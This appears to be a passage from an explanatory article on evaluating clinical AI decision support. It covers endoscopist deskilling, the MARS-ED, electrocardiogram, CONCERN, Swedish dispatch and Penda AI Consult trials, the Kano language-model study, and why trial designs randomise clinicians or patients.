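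A later study did not find the same decline in detection without AI after the software arrived. The 2025 editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* describes how Okumura and colleagues followed endoscopists at one centre for three years and compared more than 4,700 matched colonoscopies. Endoscopists who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients at the start improved, even when working without the software, while those with lower rates neither clearly improved nor declined.

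The editorial calls this the first robust evidence that long-term use does not deskill endoscopists, which is too strong for an observational study at a single centre. Some of the researchers had developed the software, and none of the endoscopists were beginners, who may be most at risk of losing skill. Better equipment or training over the three years could also have hidden a small decline. But the study was much longer than the Polish one, and its results make it less likely that decline is inevitable.

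The answer also affects how to interpret trials of the software. Budzyń and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the detection rate by 8.1 points. If the Polish endoscopists found adenomas in 22.4% of patients without AI and 30.5% with it, a trial would show a gain of 8.1 points, but the gain over their original 28.4% would be only 2.1 points. Zhou is cautious about this explanation because it depends on whether the endoscopists in each trial had already used AI.

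Software that works in trials can also fail to help a particular department. Zhou's unit at Stanford tried a different system for three months and found adenomas in 40.1% of patients when using it and 41.8% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The unit stopped using the system.

A department that keeps such software could schedule regular AI-free days and watch for a decline, for example by keeping a running total, called a cumulative sum, for each endoscopist. With a target detection rate of 25%, each colonoscopy that finds an adenoma adds 0.75 and each one that doesn't subtracts 0.25. An endoscopist who finds adenomas in 25 of 100 patients ends at zero, and one who finds them in 20 ends at −5. The total varies a lot by chance at first. In the Polish study, each endoscopist performed an average of only 34 colonoscopies without AI after its introduction. With a measured rate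 of 22% in 34 patients, the true rate could plausibly be from about 12% to 39%, so a department would need many more AI-free procedures before drawing conclusions about one person.

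## Randomised trials in patient care: whether decisions and outcomes change

Usage logs record how clinicians respond to a tool. To find out whether patients benefit, researchers have to compare similar patients treated with and without it. Randomisation is the most reliable way to make the groups similar.

A tool's output helps a patient only if it is right, a clinician notices it, the clinician changes a decision because of it, and the new decision makes the patient better off. Losses at each step multiply:

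Patients helped = patients with a preventable problem × share the tool identifies × share of those outputs that clinicians notice × share of noticed outputs that improve a decision × share of improved decisions that change the outcome

Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a preventable problem. The tool identifies 60% of them, clinicians notice 90% of those outputs and improve treatment in half of the cases they notice, and the better treatment changes the outcome for one patient in five. About five patients benefit (100 × 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 5.4), before subtracting anyone harmed by wrong advice. If the tool identified every problem, the number would rise to 9. If clinicians instead improved treatment in every case they noticed, it would rise to about 11.

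A trial that measures only deaths cannot show at which step the benefit was lost. SHAKED, the emergency department system, probably lost much of its possible effect because physicians stopped opening it. Other trials have measured several of these steps.

### An accurate score that changed one treatment plan

The MARS-ED trial at Maastricht University Medical Center in the Netherlands tested RISKINDEX, a model that uses age, sex and the results of at least four routine laboratory tests to estimate an emergency patient's risk of dying within 31 days. *Machine learning for risk stratification in the emergency department (MARS-ED) study protocol* (van Dam, van Doorn and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure. After a physician had fully assessed a patient, a researcher asked how concerned the physician was, how ill the patient seemed, and whether the patient's death within 31 days would be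 a surprise. For patients in the intervention group, the researcher then showed the physician the score and the average risk for patients of the same age and sex, and asked whether the physician wanted to change the treatment plan.

ReachMD's *MARS-ED Trial* (2026) reports results for 1,303 patients, of whom 90 died within 31 days. The score had an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.73 to 0.76 for the physicians' answers to the three questions, so it ranked patients better than the physicians' intuition did. But physicians changed the plan for only 1 of the 644 patients whose score they saw. Admissions, length of stay and intensive care use were similar in the two groups, and 45 patients died in each.

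This is partly because the score matched the physician's expectation for 46.8% of patients, so the physician had no reason to reconsider. But the score was higher or lower than expected for another 51%, or about 330 patients, and the plan changed for at most one of them.

The timing may also have mattered, because physicians had already made a preliminary plan when they saw the score. However, health workers in a Nigerian study wrote a complete plan before they saw advice from a language model, and they still changed the prescriptions for more than half of their patients.

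The Nigerian advice named particular drugs and tests, while RISKINDEX gave only a risk of death, and a physician cannot tell from a high risk alone what to do next. An elderly patient with advanced cancer may have a high risk that no treatment can lower, and a physician who has already admitted a patient and started antibiotics may have nothing more to do. The score also came largely from laboratory results that the physician could already see. The lack of an obvious next step therefore seems the most likely explanation, although the trial did not test this by pairing some of the scores with a recommended action.

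### Risk scores that did affect care

Other trials show that a warning can help without recommending a treatment. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a 2026 review, describes one in which a model analysed the electrocardiograms of patients admitted to hospital and warned the responsible physician about those at high risk of death. The trial randomised 15,965 patients under the care of 39 physicians. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the intervention group had died, compared with 4.3% in the control group, or about one fewer death for every 143 patients. The benefit was mainly among patients whose electrocardiograms the model classified as high-risk. Their hazard of death was 31% lower (95% confidence interval 10% to 47%).

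This is a surprisingly large effect for a warning message, so other hospitals should repeat the trial. If the effect is real, the result may differ from that of MARS-ED partly because the warning gave physicians information they didn't already have, since a model can find patterns in an electrocardiogram that a physician reading it would miss. The warning also singled out high-risk patients, whereas the Maastricht physicians saw a score for everyone in the intervention group. MARS-ED was much too small to detect a difference of 0.7 percentage points in deaths, but the score also had little chance to affect deaths because only one plan changed.

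CONCERN, which predicts deterioration from nurses' documentation patterns, also warns clinicians without recommending a treatment. In a randomised trial published in 2025, Rossetti and colleagues reported lower mortality and shorter hospital stays among patients whose care teams had the tool. Nurses and physicians could see CONCERN's green, yellow or red rating as the patient's condition changed, which gave them more chances to act than a single score shown after the plan was made. They could, for example, re-examine a patient whose rating was yellow. The trial compared care with and without the whole tool, so it does not show which features mattered.

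A Swedish trial tested a model's risk scores in situations where dispatchers had too few ambulances for the low-priority patients waiting and had to decide immediately who would get the first one. *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* reports that dispatchers with the scores prioritised the patient with the worst vital signs in 68.3% of cases, compared with 62.5% without them. The evidence is borderline, with an odds ratio of 1.28 (95% confidence interval 1.00 to 1.63). The estimated odds ratio would have been 1.56 if dispatchers had always followed the model. The main result concerns who got the ambulance and does not show whether patients recovered better.

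Medical Xpress (2024) reports that in a large trial in South Australian emergency departments, AI-based decision support for patients with suspected heart problems increased the use of evidence-based care but did not improve clinical outcomes.

### How Penda Health designed its alerts

Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, has tested a language model on a much wider range of decisions. Most of Penda's patients see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma and often works without a physician to consult.

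*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda developed AI Consult. The first version, introduced in February 2024, gave feedback when a clinician clicked a button. Clinicians used it in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice. The second version, introduced in January 2025, runs automatically. Whenever the clinician finishes typing in an important field, such as the diagnosis or medication, the software sends the record so far to OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o. A green tick means the model found no problem. A yellow bell signals a moderate concern that the clinician can choose to read, and a red alert is a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing.

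Penda had first considered running the check when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. Testing showed that this was too late, because by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. Penda's quality team also had to decide what deserved a red alert. It included missing vital signs because clinicians need them to choose tests and make a diagnosis. Gaps in the patient's history at first triggered too many alerts, so the team made that threshold more lenient. These decisions were mostly clinical, though the team implemented them by rewriting the instructions and examples in the model's prompt.

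Penda gave the tool to about half of its clinicians and compared the two groups over 39,849 visits. Independent physicians reviewed the records for errors. The last column of the table is calculated from the other two and is approximate.

| Type of error | Relative reduction with AI Consult | Visits with the tool per error avoided | Approximate change in error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the history | 32% | 11.3 | 28% to 19% |
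| Ordering tests | 10% | 27.8 | 36% to 32% |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 18.1 | 35% to 29% |
| Treatment | 13% | 13.9 | 55% to 48% |

This improvement grew after an initial period, when Penda began encouraging clinicians to use the tool's advice and helping them understand it, so the tool alone did not produce all of it. A hospital that installed the same software without this effort might benefit less.

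Clinicians also seemed to learn from the alerts. Among those with the tool, the share of visits in which the model's first response was red fell from 45% to 35%. These clinicians may have become better at assessing patients or learned what to write to avoid a pop-up. The reviewers could not easily tell which, because they judged the records. This doubt applies particularly to the improvement in history-taking errors, since a clinician can ask a question and not record the answer.

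In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients treated with the tool and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance. Staff from Penda and OpenAI did most of the work, which was another reason for a more independent trial.

### The randomised trial at Penda

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomised 103 clinical officers at Penda's 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult. They enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, unexpectedly needing emergency or more advanced care, and safety problems such as a missed diagnosis. Researchers telephoned patients on days 3 and 14, and physicians who did not know a patient's group decided which events counted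 as treatment failure.

In a review of 2,000 visits, officers with AI Consult had 1.74 times the control group's odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis and 1.71 times the odds of recording an appropriate treatment plan. But treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%). After adjustment for the clinic and the clinical officer, the odds ratio for treatment failure was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08).

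The raw percentages slightly favour the control group, while the adjusted odds ratio favours AI Consult. The two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic treated 23% of the AI group's patients but only 8.6% of the control group's. If failure rates differ between clinics, an uneven spread can reverse the overall comparison. Suppose the tool cuts treatment failure from 4% to 3% at clinic A and from 1% to 0.75% at clinic B. If 60% of the AI group but only 30% of the control group attend clinic A, the overall failure rate is higher with the tool (2.1%) than without it (1.9%).

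The adjusted figure is therefore the better estimate, but it depends more on the statistical model than a simple comparison of two balanced groups would. It was fairly stable here. Adjusting further for patient and visit characteristics gave an odds ratio of 0.72, and the estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the tool, although each clinic's estimate was imprecise.

### What clinicians did with the red alerts

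A panel of family physicians reviewed 1,000 of the trial's red alerts and considered 92% of the model's responses mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers fully followed the advice in 19.5% of the reviewed cases, partly followed it in 57.3% and did not follow it in 23.2%.

The panel judged the officer's response unjustified in 716 cases (71.6%). Outright refusals cannot account for most of these. Officers refused the advice or followed it fully in only 427 cases overall, so in at least 289 of the unjustified cases they followed part of it. Many officers presumably fixed one problem and left another.

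Much of the possible benefit was therefore probably lost when officers noticed the advice but did not act on it. Agweyu and colleagues added no incentives or enforcement to increase uptake during the trial. Asking officers why they did not act, as with dismissed sepsis alerts, could show whether they disagreed with the model or had another reason, such as a patient who could not afford a test.

Better records also did not lead to clear changes in specific treatments. Correct antibiotic use, diagnosis of high blood pressure and referral of malnourished children were similar in the two groups, though some of these comparisons involved few patients. Spending on antibiotics fell by an estimated $0.15 per patient, while running the model cost $0.04. The saving is small, and the comparison leaves out the cost of developing and supporting the tool.

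### Whether better notes mean better care

A study in Kano, Nigeria, suggests that reviewers who read only the notes may overestimate the benefit of AI assistance. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), a working paper that has not been peer-reviewed, covers 660 patients and 21 community health workers at two clinics. A health worker examined each patient, wrote a plan, received feedback from a language model, and could then revise the plan. A physician independently examined and treated the same patient, and later compared the health worker's two plans without being told which was which.

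No patient received the health worker's plan, so this was not a trial of two kinds of treatment. The researchers randomised only the order in which the physician saw the two plans, and a software error limited that part of the analysis to about 450 patients. But both plans concerned the same patient, so differences between patients could not distort the comparison. The physicians also knew things about the patients that the health workers might have missed or left out of their notes.

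After receiving the feedback, health workers revised the prescriptions for 54% of patients, the diagnoses for 41% and the tests for 33%. They said that the model had helped them provide better care in 95% of cases, but the physicians saw little improvement. The physicians found an error in 64.2% of the original plans, and that share fell by an estimated 0.9 percentage points after the feedback. Missing medications became slightly less common, falling by 2.5 points from 38.3%, but the revised plans also included more tests that the physicians considered useless.

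Laboratory results were similarly mixed. The researchers offered tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anaemia to patients with relevant symptoms, so they could check some decisions without relying on anyone's opinion. After feedback, health workers ordered 27 more anaemia tests, only one of which was positive. They also removed 31 malaria tests from their plans, 30 of which were negative. For the patient whose test was positive, the model's feedback was to confirm a positive malaria test before giving treatment, but the health worker deleted the test and left the malaria drug in the plan.

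The health workers were also poor at distinguishing good suggestions from bad. Abaluck and colleagues used another language model to classify each suggestion by whether it would bring the plan closer to the physician's. The percentages below are calculated from the average number of suggestions per patient.

| Effect of the suggestion | Suggestions per patient | Followed per patient | Share followed |
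|---|---|---|---|
| Closer to the physician's plan | 1.98 | 0.74 | 37% |
| Further from the physician's plan | 1.32 | 0.44 | 34% |
| Unclear | 0.45 | 0.09 | 19% |

Health workers followed helpful suggestions only slightly more often than unhelpful ones. The physician's plan is an imperfect standard, because two competent clinicians can treat the same patient differently. Even so, the result gives little reason to think clinicians will reliably filter out a language model's poor advice. The health workers' incomplete notes only partly explain the poor advice. When the researchers gave the model the physician's description of each patient instead, its suggestions about tests improved, but it still made more than one suggestion per patient that would have moved the plan further from the physician's.

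Academic physicians reviewed the notes for 59 of the patients, and the share of plans in which they found errors was 15.8 percentage points lower after revision. The treating physicians saw no clear improvement in the same 59 cases. Much of the disagreement concerned patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The academic reviewers had more training and may have given more weight to the long-term danger, while the treating physicians may have known that a patient was unlikely to follow a more intensive treatment. The researchers chose these cases because the original plans were poor or the treating physician's rating had changed a lot, so the 15.8-point drop cannot be generalised to all patients.

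The Kano result is a good reason not to treat better notes as a substitute for better outcomes. The improvement at Penda may still have gone beyond the notes, because Penda's clinical officers were treating real patients, while the Kano health workers knew that no one would carry out their plans.

### No detected effect and no effect

"No statistically significant difference" can mean that a tool makes almost no difference or that the trial was too small to tell. The confidence interval usually shows which. The intervals for MARS-ED and Kano below are calculated from the published counts and standard errors.

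| Result | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| MARS-ED: treatment plans changed by the score | 0.16% | 0.0% to 0.9% |
| Kano: plans with any error after feedback | 0.9 points fewer | 4.0 fewer to 2.2 more |
| Penda trial: treatment failures per 1,000 patients | 5 fewer | 13 fewer to 1 more |
| Penda trial: odds ratio for death or hospitalisation | 0.77 | 0.30 to 1.94 |

The Maastricht result is good evidence that physicians there hardly ever changed their plans because of the score. The Kano estimate is also fairly precise, since even a reduction of 4 points would leave about 60% of plans with an error.

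The Penda trial is less conclusive, because its results are compatible with either a useful reduction in treatment failures or a very small increase. Agweyu and colleagues designed it to detect a fall from 2% to 1%, which is a large effect to expect from software when many patients recover whatever the clinician does. They state that large, clinically meaningful effects are unlikely, but the interval for the odds ratio includes a 45% reduction in the odds. It would be more accurate to say that the trial did not show a reduction in treatment failure than to say that AI Consult "did not reduce" it.

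The trial provides even less evidence about rare serious harm. Fourteen patients in the AI group and 17 in the control group died or went to hospital, and an independent review did not attribute any of these events to the tool. The interval still includes a near doubling of the odds. Simulations suggested that detecting a modest difference in such events could require more than 100,000 patients. Since few clinic networks could run a trial that large, they will probably also have to rely on measures closer to the decision, such as whether a patient with a positive test received the right drug.

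### Who receives the output, and when

The studies put different information in front of different people, which makes their results hard to rank.

| Study | Who saw the output, and when | What it told them | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MARS-ED | Emergency physician, after making a plan | Risk of death within 31 days | One of 644 plans changed |
| Electrocardiogram warning | Physician responsible for a patient in hospital | High risk of death | 90-day deaths of 3.6% against 4.3% |
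| CONCERN | Nurses and physicians, during the hospital stay | Risk of deterioration, shown as a colour | Lower mortality and shorter stays |
| Swedish dispatch trial | Ambulance dispatcher, when choosing between patients | Relative risk of the patients waiting | Sicker patient chosen in 68.3% of cases against 62.5% |
| Penda trial | Clinical officer, while completing the record | A specific problem and an action to consider | Better records, no clear change in treatment failure |
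| Kano study | Community health worker, after writing a plan | Specific changes to the plan | Many changes, little improvement |

Specific suggestions led people to change more decisions than RISKINDEX did, but those changes were not necessarily right. In Kano, more than a third of the suggestions would have moved the plan further from the physician's. A warning without a recommendation leaves the clinician to choose what to do, which may work better when the clinician is well trained and can examine the patient again.

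Staff with less training, such as clinical officers and community health workers, may gain the most from a tool but be the least able to recognise bad advice, like the beginners in the interview studies. Penda also had regular audits and feedback before the trial, so a clinic without them might benefit more from the tool but might also find it harder to get staff to use it.

Comparing separate studies cannot show whether timing, training or a suggested next step made the difference. A better test would randomise physicians to receive the same score before or after they make a plan, and with or without a suggested next step. If plans changed only when the score came with a next step, a hospital would know to redesign the alert rather than the model.

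### Randomising clinicians or patients

MARS-ED and the electrocardiogram trial randomised patients, so the same physician could treat people in both groups. Randomising patients balances the groups well because each contains hundreds or thousands of separately assigned people. The design works best when physicians learn little from one patient's output that they could use in treating the next. For example, a physician who learns that one patient has a 20% risk of death cannot apply that figure to another.

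AI Consult is different because clinicians can learn general lessons from its advice. Suppose a clinical officer makes treatment errors in 50% of visits without the tool and 40% with it. After two months of alerts, the officer's error rate without the tool has fallen to 44%. A trial that randomised the officer's patients would then show a benefit of 4 percentage points (44% versus 40%), although the tool had reduced errors by 10 points. The fall in red first responses in Penda's 2025 study suggests that this could happen. Agweyu and colleagues therefore randomised clinical officers, who kept the same assignment throughout the trial.

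A warning may also lead a physician to spend more time with one patient and less with another in the same trial. If the second patient is in the control group, the trial would overstate the tool's benefit, because some of the difference would come from worse care for the controls. Randomising clinicians instead of patients reduces this problem but does not remove it if the clinicians share nurses, beds or equipment.

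The drawback of randomising clinicians is that their patients do not count as fully independent evidence. An unusually careful officer may get good results with or without the tool, and all of that officer's patients are in one group. Statisticians allow for this with the *design effect*:

Design effect = 1 + (average number of patients per clinician − 1) × intraclass correlation

The intraclass correlation measures how similar the outcomes of one clinician's patients are, from 0 (no more similar than other patients' outcomes) to 1 (identical). The Penda team planned for about 90 patients per officer and a design effect of 1.5, which implies a correlation of about 0.006. Even at that level, 9,000 patients would provide only as much information as 6,000 independently randomised ones. With 103 officers to assign, chance could also spread the groups unevenly across the clinics, as happened here.

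This design also did not keep the groups completely separate. Officers in the same clinic could discuss cases, and a software error briefly gave some of the control group access to AI Consult. Some control officers had probably also used the tool before the trial, since Penda introduced the first version in 2024 and gave the second to about half of its clinicians for the 2025 study. If they had learned from it, the trial would underestimate the difference between using the tool and never having used it.

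Randomising whole clinics would prevent colleagues from passing on what they learned during the trial. But Penda had only 16 clinics, so a few unusual ones could have determined the result. A larger trial could include many clinics that had never used the tool and introduce it at a random half of them.
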